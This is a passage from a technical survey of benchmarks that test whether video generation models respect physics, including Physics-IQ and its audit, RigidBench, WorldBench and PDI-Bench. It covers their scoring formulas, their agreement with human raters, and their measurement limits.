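Sora produced the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight entries, the correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, which with so few models is not statistically significant (p = 0.249). The data are too limited to establish Motamed and colleagues' conclusion that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Without Sora, the correlation in the table becomes about +0.2, and Sora lost points partly because it often cut to a new shot or moved the camera after being told not to. The results do support the narrower claim that a video can look real and still be physically wrong. For example, when a burning match went into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle suddenly appear and lit it, although each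 frame looked fine by itself.

In two small studies, the team also checked the scores against human judgement. Five computer science doctoral students who had not co-written the paper watched pairs of videos from 25 randomly chosen experiments and said which looked more physically plausible. The team blurred all the videos slightly to hide differences in sharpness. When one video was real, the students preferred it in 197 of 200 comparisons. When both came from models, they chose the video from the higher-scoring model in 67 of 100. They agreed with the ranking in 22 of 25 comparisons between Runway Gen 3 and Stable Video Diffusion, but in only 10 of 25 between the single-frame versions of VideoPoet and Lumiere, whose scores were 1.3 points apart. The score is therefore a fair guide to how two models compare only when the difference between them is large.

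### What an audit found in 2026

Developers soon began reporting Physics-IQ scores for new models and tuning their methods to raise them, so errors in the test could influence how people built models. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 reference videos, with advice from two members of the original team. They found unclear descriptions for 69 videos and unrelated movement in 59.

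Some descriptions were wrong, such as one that placed a paintbrush on a rotating platform when the brush rotated and the platform stood still. Others left out whether an action had already happened, or something else a person would need to know to predict the result. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The description omitted the ball's speed, and the model HunyuanVideo 1.5 generated a ball that stopped on the way. In the revised description, the ball rolls straight out and hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity but also gives away part of the answer.

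The auditors rewrote the descriptions to suit each model. They also added standard instructions that the camera stays fixed, that the scene is a realistic scientific demonstration, and that nothing happens except what the text describes. Without the last instruction, Wan 2.2 had turned a picture of a motionless rubber duck into a video in which a hand reached in and touched the duck.

The program had counted unrelated movement as part of the event. This movement came mostly from equipment, such as the grabbers that release a falling object or a turntable that keeps turning. Rädsch and colleagues removed it by freezing those parts of the picture, or the whole frame once the event was over.

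They also changed how the score combines the videos. The original divides one average by another, so an experiment with very repeatable takes counts for more. If the two takes overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and by 0.3 in another, a model that matches as well as a second take adds three times as much to the total in the first. The new version scores each video separately:

score = ¼ × [min(1, r_MSE/v_MSE) + the sum of min(1, v/r) over the three overlap measures]

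Here v is the value from comparing the model's video with the first take, and r is the value from comparing the second take with the first. The final score is the average over all videos. Pixel error now makes up a quarter of the score, so wrong colours or shading hurt the score more than before.

Rädsch and colleagues ran six more recent models, four times each, from a single frame and text.

| Model | Original test | Verified test |
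|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of models, four changed order. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, partly because it had gained more than the others from the unrelated movement. The new formula raised every model's score but didn't change the order. Better descriptions alone doubled Sora 2's original score, from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly because the camera moved less, but they slightly lowered another model's score. This difference suggests that the original scores depended a good deal on how each model responded to instructions.

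Sora 2's score also changed over time. In a single run in October 2025, with the original descriptions, it scored 42.8 on the original test. By December it scored 13.5, and in April 2026 it scored 12.7. Its pixel error rose from 0.005 to about 0.042 over the first two months, as it would if the camera had started to move. On the verified recordings and formula, the October run scores 40.6, more than any model in the table. It seems unlikely that the model lost most of its physical knowledge in two months, so a score for a commercial service describes its behavior on a particular date.

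Other models have scored in the same range since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*, report verified scores of 31.87 for CogVideoX-5B, 26.34 for a smaller version of Wan 2.2, 20.90 for SkyReels-V2 and 15.33 for SANA-Video 2.0. They distinguish two ways a video can go wrong. The sampling process may produce something to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a ball that suddenly jumps to another place, or the model may assign a high probability to something impossible, such as a ball that bounces higher each time. Their method corrects for both during generation, without retraining the model. It raised the score of SkyReels-V2 to 23.78 and that of the smaller Wan 2.2 to 28.44. Wan's gain came from better predictions of where things moved, while its results for timing and pixel error became slightly worse.

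### Measuring the path of each object

A developer can't tell from a low Physics-IQ score whether a ball took the wrong path, changed shape or rolled correctly in front of a moving background. To separate these errors, *RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026) uses a simulator, which records the exact position of every object in every frame. The artificial scenes may again put models at a disadvantage, though the rendering is photorealistic. The test has five tasks: a falling object, a bouncing object, two objects rolling down ramps into each other, an object rolling into a row of three others, and an object dropping onto a cluster. Each model receives the first frame and a short text for each of 100 clips, which are about two seconds long. Three-quarters of the clips contain objects or settings that don't appear in the test's own training videos.

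RigidBench reports ten measures and doesn't combine them. Seven were already in use, and Jain and Wu added three. To measure error in an object's path in three dimensions, they follow points on the object, estimate their depth with another neural network, and calculate the distance between the object's predicted and true positions. They divide the result by how far the objects really moved from start to finish. To check this measure, they shifted objects by up to half a metre directly towards or away from the camera. The usual error in the image stayed at zero, while the new measure rose as much as it did for a sideways shift.

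The identity measure compares small patches around matching points in the real and predicted videos, using a network trained to represent images. It detects an apple that turns into a tomato. At full strength, swapping one object for another raised the measure 6.3 times as much as altering the brightness curve of the same patch, compared with 1.3 times for a plain comparison of pixels. The low sensitivity to brightness is useful for recognising objects but makes the measure a poor test of shading. The background measure tracks up to 200 points outside the objects, subtracts any movement they all share, such as from a camera pan, and calculates the warping that remains. Average warping ranged from about 0.4 to 1.7 pixels.

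The table compares the two path errors with SSIM, a common measure of how similar two frames look, for which 1 means identical.

| Model | SSIM (higher is better) | Path error in 3D, relative to the distance moved | Path error in the image, as a share of its height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 0.925 | 2.64 | 20.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.912 | 2.76 | 18.6% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.909 | 2.84 | 28.2% |
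| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.902 | 2.63 | 20.4% |
| Grok Imagine | 0.901 | 2.30 | 18.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.879 | 2.47 | 20.3% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.735 | 2.02 | 18.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.722 | 1.98 | 18.7% |

The models whose frames looked most like the reference tended to have the largest errors in 3D, with a correlation of 0.89. This can happen because a small falling object fills little of the frame, so a model can get a high SSIM by keeping the background still, even if it gets the fall wrong. Repeating the last frame did well in the early next-frame experiments for the same reason. But a slight movement of the whole picture lowers SSIM a lot, even if the object falls correctly.

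The strength of the reversal depends on the 3D measure. When path error is measured in the image instead, the correlation across the same eight models is only about 0.34, and Kling 3.0 has both the smallest path error and the second-highest SSIM. There is also reason to doubt the size of the 3D errors. An object that hung in the air instead of falling should have an error of about 1 or less, because it would never be farther from the true position than the length of the fall. Yet the models averaged between 3.8 and 5.7 on free fall. Some of this error probably comes from mistakes in the estimated depth, which Jain and Wu acknowledge as a limit on accuracy. They attribute the poor free-fall results to early mistakes, which carry over into every later frame of a fall, whereas a collision is brief. Both explanations may be right. In either case, high frame similarity is not evidence that a model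 has predicted the motion.

Jain and Wu then trained the smaller Wan 2.2 on 5,000 videos they had simulated. Its 3D path error fell by a fifth, from 2.64 to 2.11, and its path error in the image fell from 20 to 15 per cent. SSIM barely changed, from 0.925 to 0.927. Free fall improved most. The model also did better with objects and settings absent from the training videos, so it hadn't just memorised them, but training and testing used the same five kinds of event. The researchers used the same 100 clips to choose the best stage of training and to report the result, so the true improvement may be somewhat smaller.

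They also tested whether a linear readout could recover physical information from the model's internal activity. It could recover an object's current position at every layer, but it recovered velocity poorly. When they removed the part of the activity that carried position, the model became much worse at its training task of removing noise. Removing other parts of comparable size did far less harm. This goes further than the early decoding experiments on rotating faces because it shows that the model uses the position information. The weak result for velocity is harder to interpret, since the model might store motion in a form that a linear readout misses, or work it out from positions at different times.

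### When more than one outcome is possible

Comparing a prediction with one recording works best when the event has only one possible outcome. If LeCun's balanced pen fell to the left in the recording, a valid prediction that it falls to the right will overlap with the recording very little. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that Physics-IQ can penalise such valid alternatives.

Scoring relative to a second take helps with ordinary variation, but how much it helps depends on the formula. Suppose a repeated take overlaps the first by either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chance. A perfect simulator would behave like a third take. Over many such experiments, the original formula divides the simulator's average overlap by the second take's average. Both are 0.6, so the simulator gets full marks. The verified formula divides within each video and caps the result at 1. In a quarter of cases, the simulator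 gets 0.4 where the second take got 0.8, for a score of 0.5. The cap prevents the opposite cases from offsetting this, so the average is 0.875. The verified score is easier to trace to individual videos, but even a simulator with perfect physics would probably score below 100.

Sometimes the model also lacks information it needs to predict the outcome. RigidBench uses the same text, that an object "is dropping", for both free fall and bouncing. In the bouncing task, the simulator makes the surface twice as bouncy as usual, but neither the picture nor the text reveals this. Jain and Wu therefore describe their path measures as fidelity to one reference, not as a general test of physical plausibility.

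Students in the human studies only had to say which video looked more plausible, not match it to a recording, and they still rejected nearly every generated one. If the original models had mostly produced valid alternatives to the recorded event, the students would have chosen them more often. The models' low scores must therefore have come largely from real mistakes, though this may not be true of newer models.

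A tester can also generate several continuations and choose among them. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues did this in *GEOPHYS* (2026) with a model called MAGI-1, and raised its score on the original Physics-IQ from 50.01 to 64.50. Their program chooses without using the recording of the real outcome. It passes each frame through networks trained on still images and selects videos whose representations change smoothly between frames, because objects that jump or vanish make them change abruptly. Internò and colleagues don't claim that these networks understand physics. The higher score is further evidence that a score can understate a model's ability, though part of the gain may come from avoiding sudden cuts and camera movements. Choosing the sample closest to the recording would be a much weaker test, because it would reward lucky guesses.

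A high score on these tests is more informative than a low one. A model is unlikely to match the place and timing of dozens of unusual events by luck, so a score near the maximum would be strong evidence of physical knowledge, provided the events were new to the model. A low score could result from poor physical knowledge, but also from a moving camera, missing information or a prediction that was physically possible but didn't match what happened. Testing for what all valid outcomes have in common, such as a pen staying the same length whichever way it falls, can help narrow down the cause.

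## Checking apparent size against the laws of perspective

An object's apparent size has to match its distance in every valid continuation of a video, so a tester can check apparent size even when the outcome is uncertain. One approach compares the object's outline with the true outline from a simulation or recording. Another multiplies the object's apparent height by its estimated depth and checks that the product stays constant, which requires no reference video.

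### Objects that approach or recede

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one physical concept at a time, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. One part of the benchmark estimates constants such as gravity from generated videos. The other covers intuitive physics: motion, persistence behind obstacles, support, and how size and position change with viewpoint. For this last concept, a single simulated object moves towards or away from the camera at a random starting speed. The object is either a sphere or an irregular shape from a library of 51,000 three-dimensional models. There are 25 videos for each combination of direction and object type, and the team also filmed 10 to 14 real clips for each concept.

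A model receives the opening frames and generates the rest. SAM 2, a network that separates objects from their background, starts from the object's known position in the first frame and follows it through the video. The score is the average IoU between the resulting masks and the true ones. SAM 2 adds little error, since its masks for the real clips had an average IoU of 0.94 with hand-drawn ones.

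The team also compared the scores with ratings from 50 people, who each rated 60 videos from 1 to 10. The correlation with IoU was 0.85 for quality of motion, 0.77 for realism, 0.71 for overall quality and 0.66 for consistency. None of the ratings was specifically about size, but the results suggest that IoU reflects errors that viewers notice.

For this part of the benchmark, the researchers tested Nvidia's Cosmos models, which can continue a video. The table gives each model's scores on the simulated clips and its size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

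| Model | Object approaching | Object receding | Sphere approaching | Sphere receding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 (5B), 33 frames | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Cosmos-1 (7B), first 33 frames | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Cosmos-1 (7B), 121 frames | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Cosmos-2 (2B) | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Cosmos-2 (14B) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2B) | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

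Scores depended heavily on the length of the prediction. The larger Cosmos-1 scored 0.71 on approaching spheres over its first 33 frames but only 0.25 over all 121. The 14-billion-parameter Cosmos-2 scored lower than the small version in all four columns. Every model did worse with irregular objects when they approached than when they receded, but the opposite was true of spheres.

On the real clips of changing size, the models scored between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 on the real clips of support. Every model's size score was less than half as high on the real clips as on the four simulated scenarios. Cosmos-2.5, for example, averaged 0.09 on the real clips and 0.35 on the simulated scenarios. Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that models perform about equally well on simulated and real videos therefore doesn't hold for size.

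These low scores probably come mostly from objects that are in the wrong place or have changed into something else, so they don't show that the models get perspective wrong. An error in size alone would have to be large to score this low. If a predicted disc and the true one have the same centre, an IoU of 0.09 means that one is only 30 per cent as wide as the other. It is also easier to get a high overlap score on support, because an object that rests on a table stays where it was in the opening frames.

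### Why errors grow as an object approaches

The width of a ball's image is fD/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, D is the ball's real diameter and Z is its distance from the camera. If the ball approaches at speed v, the width grows by fDv/Z² pixels per second. Dividing the width by its rate of growth cancels the focal length and the diameter and leaves Z/v, the time until the ball reaches the camera.

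In 1976, Lee proposed in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* that drivers could use this quantity, now usually called time to contact, to control their braking without knowing their distance or speed. It is also useful in sport, where players have to start closing their hands before the ball arrives (*Optic Flow*). The table applies the formula to the football from the earlier examples, now approaching at 1 m per second.

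| Depth of the ball | Width of its image | Rate of growth | Width divided by rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 55 pixels | 14 pixels per second | 4 s |
| 2 m | 110 pixels | 55 pixels per second | 2 s |
| 1 m | 220 pixels | 220 pixels per second | 1 s |
| 0.5 m | 440 pixels | 880 pixels per second | 0.5 s |

Each time the distance halves, the image's width doubles and its rate of growth quadruples, so an error in the predicted motion has a larger effect when the ball is close. Suppose a model underestimates the ball's speed by 10 per cent. If the ball approaches from 4 m to 1 m in three seconds, the model places it at 1.3 m and makes its image 23 per cent too narrow. If the ball recedes from 1 m to 4 m in three seconds, the model places it at 3.7 m and makes its image only 8 per cent too wide. Even with the centres aligned, the overlap would be 0.59 for the approaching ball and 0.86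 for the receding one.

A viewer would probably notice the error as the ball approaches. The predicted ball is 1.3 m away and moving at 0.9 m per second, so its time to contact is 1.44 seconds instead of 1. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* cites experiments by Regan and Hamstra in which people could detect differences of roughly 7 to 13 per cent in time to contact.

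The geometry accounts for the results with irregular objects, but it makes the wrong prediction for spheres. One possible reason is that an approaching chair or vase shows increasing detail, which the model has to generate, while a sphere has the same outline from every side. Small jitters in position also reduce overlap less when the image is large. The speeds in the approaching and receding clips were random, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Simulating the same path in both directions could settle this.

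### Testing whether height times depth stays constant

Unlike the overlap score, PDI-Bench, the test by Wu and colleagues mentioned in the first section, does not require a known outcome. It relies on the rule that a rigid object's apparent height times its depth stays constant, which the team calls the scale-depth invariant. The team wrote 28 descriptions, such as a school bus driving away down a suburban street and a tractor turning at the edge of a field. Six models, given only the text, generated a video from each description. The baseline was 15 real clips from the stock-footage site Pexels.

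SAM 2 marks the object in every frame, and the height of its mask gives the apparent height h. Another network, MegaSaM, estimates the depth of every pixel and the movement of the camera, which together give each pixel a position in three-dimensional space. CoTracker3 then follows individual points on the object from frame to frame. The scale error in a frame is

|ln(h × Z) − ln(h × Z at the start)|

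Here Z is the median depth of the object's pixels, and the starting value is the median over the first five frames.

Suppose a car drives from 10 m to 20 m away from the camera. Its depth doubles, so its image should shrink to half its original height. If the image shrinks only to 60 per cent, height times depth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its starting value, and the error is ln 1.2, or 0.18. The logarithm gives equal errors for growth and shrinkage by the same factor, so a car whose image fell to about 42 per cent, as if the car itself had shrunk by a factor of 1.2, would also have an error of 0.18. The program squares the errors from all the frames, averages them and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to large errors.

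The motion term follows the object's centre in three dimensions and penalises sudden changes of speed or direction, so it measures smoothness rather than agreement with any law of motion. The formula divides acceleration by a reference speed that is at least twice the median acceleration. A ball that falls with constant acceleration therefore gets a penalty of about 0.1 at most, even if gravity in the video is twice as strong as it should be.

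The rigidity term compares the distances between pairs of tracked points with the same distances in the first frame. If three pairs are at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times their original distances, their typical deviation from the median is 0.1, so the rigidity term is 0.1. But if the whole object swells uniformly by half, every distance is 1.5 times the original, so the rigidity term is zero and the swelling affects only the scale term.

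The overall score is 40 per cent scale, 40 per cent motion and 20 per cent rigidity. Lower is better throughout.

| Source of the videos | Scale | Motion | Rigidity | Overall | 95% interval for the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.29 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17–0.41 |
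| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.72 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.26–1.08 |
| Sora | 1.68 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.27–1.48 |
| HunyuanVideo | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.31–1.60 |

A scale error of 0.066 means that the product of height and depth drifts by about 7 per cent. An error of 0.23 means a drift of 26 per cent, and 0.75 means slightly more than a doubling. Sora's 1.68 would be a factor of five. The overall score clearly separates real video from every model, but it separates the models from one another much less well. Seedance and HunyuanVideo are the only two models whose intervals do not overlap. The motion term varies little, and the scale term makes up about 80 per cent of Sora's total.

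Seven computer vision experts also rated 15 real clips and 15 from each model on a scale from 1 (realistic) to 10 (catastrophic failure). Their average ratings put the models in the same order as the automatic score, which Wu and colleagues present as perfect agreement. The exact match is partly luck, because Seedance averaged 2.96 and CogVideoX-3 averaged 2.97, and Veo and Wan were just as close. The ratings do confirm the broad division, with real video at 1.57 and Sora and HunyuanVideo rated worst.

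### Which motions cause the errors

The scale-depth invariant applies best when an object moves straight towards or away from the camera. The next table gives the scale error for this group and two others.

| Source of the videos | Straight towards or away | Camera following the object | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.06 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
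| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Sora | 0.27 | 2.84 | 0.60 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.97 |

HunyuanVideo, the worst model overall, did best on straight motion. Its error of 0.06 is a drift of about 6 per cent, while Veo's 0.43 is a drift of more than 50 per cent. The straight-motion results are the best evidence on perspective in PDI-Bench, and they show that at least some models can shrink a receding object at nearly the right rate. However, they come from only six descriptions, and in five of them the object moves away. Only one, of an approaching train, tests the harder direction.

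When the camera keeps pace with a moving object, the object's depth hardly changes, so a model can do well by drawing it at a constant size. Most models did well, but Sora's average error was 2.84. Its error rose to 4.87 when vehicles turned corners, compared with 0.30 for Seedance, 0.29 for CogVideoX-3 and 0.11 for real video. When something briefly hid part of the object, HunyuanVideo had an error of 5.38, compared with 0.11 for Seedance and 0.16 for Sora. Wu and colleagues conclude that HunyuanVideo does not retain an object's size when part of the object is hidden.

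In at least some clips, errors this large are more likely to come from a failure of the measuring tools than from the videos themselves. An average of 4.87 means that height times depth changed by a factor of about 130. The frames are 512 pixels high, so even an object that grew from a single pixel to fill the frame would raise the logarithm of its height by only 6.2. The formula replaces any height or depth close to zero with a small positive number, because zero has no logarithm. If SAM 2 lost the object for a few frames and the program kept those frames, the object would appear to shrink enormously. A vision-language model checked the masks and should have caught some of these cases.

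A few such clips can determine a model's rank. The 11 clips with a following camera or a turning vehicle account for about nine-tenths of Sora's total scale error, and the six with partly hidden objects account for more than 60 per cent of HunyuanVideo's. A median, reported with the share of failed clips, would better describe the typical clip.

Some of the error also comes from objects that do not fit the rule. The descriptions of animals include an octopus with waving tentacles, a snake sliding through flowers and a peacock shaking its tail. These animals' height in the image changes as they move, even at a constant distance. Hiding a car's wheels behind a guardrail also reduces the height of its mask without changing its depth. Even in real video, where the error cannot be a failure of physics, the scale error rises from 0.02 for straight motion to 0.11 for turning vehicles.

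Wu and colleagues also tested a model on videos longer than its training clips. They used a version of Wan 2.1 that generates video sequentially and was trained on 81-frame clips, and had it generate 129 frames. Its motion stayed fairly smooth, at 0.32, but its scale error averaged 2.86. The error was 0.15 when the camera followed the object and 2.85 for straight motion. The team attributes this to the model gradually losing information about the object's original size, which would fit how errors carry over in sequential generation. Very large averages may again reflect lost masks, so comparing the first 81 frames with the last 48 would give stronger evidence.

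### How far to trust the estimated depth

The method depends on depth that another network has estimated from the same video. In the example of the car, an image that shrinks to 60 per cent could show a car that has reached 20 m and grown by a fifth, or an ordinary car at 16.7 m. A depth network that has learned how big cars usually are might estimate 16.7 m in either case. Height times depth would then stay constant, and the error would not affect the score.

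Depth networks can also produce geometry where none exists. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested four reconstruction networks on sets of images that could not show one scene from several sides, such as photographs of different places, copies of a single picture and random noise. All four could still return dense three-dimensional structure. COLMAP, an older program that matches visible details between pictures, can fail visibly when it finds too few matches. Scores based on COLMAP correlated up to four times as strongly with human judgements as a popular score based on the networks. But COLMAP assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so it can check a background better than a passing car. Paul and colleagues did not test MegaSaM. PDI-Bench guards against bad reconstructions by redrawing one frame from the viewpoint of another and requiring the result to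 match that second frame, though a wrong depth for one small object could pass this check.

To measure how much error the tools add, *StrideWorld* (2026), a test of video models that respond to a user's movements, compares each generated scene with a rigid one that has the same resolution, frame rate, compression and camera path. Any apparent deformation in the rigid scene must be measurement error. Every model's scenes deformed more than their rigid counterparts, and incorrect depth did not explain the difference. The 15 real clips in PDI-Bench provide a similar but less precise comparison, because they show different objects and camera movements from the generated ones.

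Cui and colleagues checked their depth estimates for a ball against its true position, recorded by motion capture. Assuming that the ball's depth never changed gave an average error of 12.5 per cent in the ratio between its depths in two frames, and their method reduced this to 4.6 per cent. An error of 4.6 per cent would add only about 0.045 to the scale term, far less than most models' scores. But the method relies partly on the width of the ball's image to decide when to correct for depth, which assumes that the ball keeps its real size. The method is therefore unsuitable for testing whether the ball grows, though it is suitable for measuring how the ball moves, which is how Cui and colleagues use it.

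Wu and colleagues also give a way to check size without estimating depth. They prove that when an object moves in a straight line, its apparent height shrinks in the same proportion as its distance from the vanishing point, the place in the image where its path would eventually end. When the car in the example has really reached 20 m, its wheels are half as far from that point as before. Its height should also be half what it was, so 60 per cent is wrong whatever depth a network estimates. They treat this check as an additional diagnostic and leave it out of the main score because it requires a straight path and a vanishing point that the program can locate reliably.

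RigidBench gives some independent support for the PDI-Bench ranking. Three models appear by name in both tests, and their 3D path errors in RigidBench put them in the same order as PDI-Bench does. But Jain and Wu also measured errors in depth alone, and on that measure the order differs, with Wan 2.2 best of the three and Veo 3.1 Fast worst.

Real video scores slightly lower than Seedance on one PDI-Bench check, MathPass. Wu and colleagues treat passing this check as a sign of geometric consistency. Real clips pass in 86.7 per cent of cases (13 of 15) and Seedance clips in 89.3 per cent (25 of 28), so one more pass among the real clips would reverse the order. A model that matches real video on this check may still have far less accurate perspective, as Seedance's scale error shows.

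The absolute value in the scale formula also hides whether objects end up too big or too small. *GenScale* (2026), a test of still images, found that image generators tend to draw objects close to a typical visual size instead of keeping their real proportions. If video models do the same, height times depth should rise as an object recedes and fall as it approaches. Random mistakes should go both ways, so keeping the sign of each error would distinguish the two. GenScale also tests whether an object has the right size relative to the things around it, which PDI-Bench cannot detect. A bus half as tall as its passengers would pass the scale-depth check as long as it stayed that size.

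### Asking a vision-language model about perspective

A vision-language model can be used to score perspective without masks or depth estimates. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of simulated robots that handle objects on a table. Qwen3-VL gives each video a perspectivity score from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is in three dimensions, based on whether size changes properly with depth, whether the lighting is consistent and whether nearer objects hide farther ones correctly. This is one of the few measures that cover both size and light, but it combines them into a single number, so a low score doesn't show which was wrong.

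The benchmark adds this rating to a comparison of estimated depth with the simulator's true depth, for a maximum of 2 points. Cosmos 3, a newer model than those in WorldBench, scored 1.78, followed by Wan 2.2 (1.63), CogVideoX 1.5 (1.60) and RoboDreamer (1.45). The original simulated videos scored lower than Cosmos 3, at 1.71, even though their perspective is perfect. This is partly because each score is an average over the video itself and four versions redrawn from three-dimensional reconstructions, and redrawing lowers the benchmark's overall score more for the original videos than for generated ones.

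Wang and colleagues describe their geometry measures as comparatively insensitive. CogVideoX 1.5 scored better than the original videos on these measures overall, but only 16.5 per cent as high on completing the robot's task. The cameras in these videos stay still and the robot works at a table, so the objects' distance from the camera changes little and a model has few chances to get their size wrong.

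It is also uncertain how well such a judge understands perspective. Upadhyay and colleagues asked ten vision-language models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about their videos. The models answered between 34 and 61 per cent of the questions about size and perspective correctly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. Qwen3-VL might do better, because it is newer than the Qwen models in that group and rating a finished video may be easier than predicting what comes next. Before relying on its ratings, a tester could show it the same simulated clip with the object's size altered by known amounts and see how large the error must be before the rating drops.

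## Checking motion against the laws of mechanics

A stricter test than PDI-Bench's check that motion is smooth is to measure an object's acceleration and compare it with what a law of mechanics requires. Like the check on apparent size, this test doesn't require a recording of the same event.

### Measuring gravity from pixels

If air resistance is small, an object that falls from rest covers a distance

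s = ½gt²

where t is the time since release and g is 9.81 m/s² near the Earth's surface. The t² is why the distance quadruples when the time doubles. Suppose the football from the earlier examples falls 3 m in front of the camera, where one metre covers 333 pixels.

| Time since release | Distance fallen | Distance in the image | Increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 65.4 pixels | 65.4 pixels |
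| 0.4 s | 0.78 m | 261.6 pixels | 196.2 pixels |
| 0.6 s | 1.77 m | 588.6 pixels | 327.0 pixels |

Each increase is 130.8 pixels larger than the one before. Dividing this by the square of the 0.2 s interval gives an acceleration of 3270 pixels per second squared, or 9.81 m/s² at 333 pixels to the metre.

A program fits the curve y = y₀ + v₀t + ½at² to the object's position in every frame, choosing the starting position y₀, the starting speed v₀ and the acceleration a that minimize the errors. Because the program estimates the starting speed, the fit also works for a ball that is already moving in the first frame, and for the vertical part of a throw.

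Using many frames matters because small errors in position cause large errors in acceleration. If a tracker misplaces the football by one pixel in the second of three consecutive frames, at 24 frames per second, the calculated acceleration is wrong by about 3.5 m/s². With frames 0.2 s apart, the same error changes the result by only 0.15 m/s².

### The constants in generated videos

Upadhyay and colleagues used this kind of fit in the part of WorldBench that estimates physical constants. They placed a checkerboard of known dimensions behind each scene so a program could work out the camera's position. The objects moved in a plane parallel to the image at a measured depth, so each pixel corresponded to the same distance. The gravity and friction scenes included a ruler to give the models a cue to the scale. The team filmed 51 clips of dropped or thrown objects, 103 of a steel block sliding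 down a ramp, and 80 of a steel ball sinking in a thick liquid.

On the real clips, the method estimated g at 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s² for drops and 9.85 ± 0.36 m/s² for throws, so it can recover g when the motion in the video is physically accurate. The table shows its estimates, in m/s², for the Cosmos models, which continued the opening frames of the real clips and of 30 simulated ones.

| Model | Real drops | Real throws | Simulated drops | Simulated throws |
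|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 (5B) | 4.2 ± 3.7 | 4.3 ± 1.3 | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Cosmos-1 (7B) | 3.5 ± 1.9 | 7.7 ± 2.9 | 7.5 ± 3.7 | 6.3 ± 1.6 |
| Cosmos-2 (2B) | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 8.2 ± 3.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 13.2 ± 4.3 |
| Cosmos-2 (14B) | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 9.1 ± 4.2 | 4.2 ± 6.7 | 2.9 ± 3.0 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2B) | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 5.4 ± 2.8 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |

The spread is more informative than the average. The small Cosmos-2 has the average closest to the true value on real drops, but if its results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.8, only about one clip in six is within 1 m/s² of 9.81. Gravity varied even between repeated continuations of the same clip. The averages also vary between sets of clips. Both versions of Cosmos-2 do best on real drops and worst on simulated ones, so a good average on one set may be luck.

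Models that start from a single image did worse. On simulated drops, Kling 3.0 averaged 5.8 m/s², Runway Gen-4.5 and Wan 2.2 both 1.2, HunyuanVideo 0.9 and LTX-2.0 0.6. CogVideoX averaged −0.2, so its objects tended to slow down as they fell or speed up as they moved upwards. A single image doesn't show the starting speed, but that doesn't explain these results, because g is the same at any speed.

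The friction test measures how fast the steel block accelerates down a ramp at a known angle θ, and calculates the coefficient of friction as

μ = (g sin θ − a)/(g cos θ)

To estimate a liquid's viscosity, the team measured the steady speed v at which a ball of radius r sinks in it. The viscosity is 2r²(ρ_s − ρ_f)g/9v, where ρ_s and ρ_f are the densities of the ball and the liquid, so a ball sinks more slowly in a thicker liquid. In videos from several of the image-to-video models, corn syrup and honey both had viscosities between about 1.3 and 3.4 pascal-seconds, compared with 5.8 for corn syrup and 13.8 for honey in the real clips. In videos from several Cosmos models, wood had a friction coefficient of 0.66 to 0.70, about twice the 0.35 measured in the real clips, and plastic had one of 0.46 to 0.61 instead of 0.22. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models make unusual materials behave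 more like average ones. Most models correctly made rubber grip better than plastic, but their ordering of the liquids was close to chance.

Most of the generated objects followed a realistic path, either straight down or along a parabola, but their acceleration along that path was wrong.

### Slow motion and unknown scale

When a video plays at half speed, a thrown ball follows the same path with half the speed and a quarter of the acceleration. The right path with too little acceleration is therefore what slow motion would produce. Slow motion would also raise the friction estimates, because the formula assumes normal gravity. On a 45-degree ramp, a block with a true friction coefficient of 0.3 would appear to have one of 0.65 if the video were slowed by a factor of 1.4.

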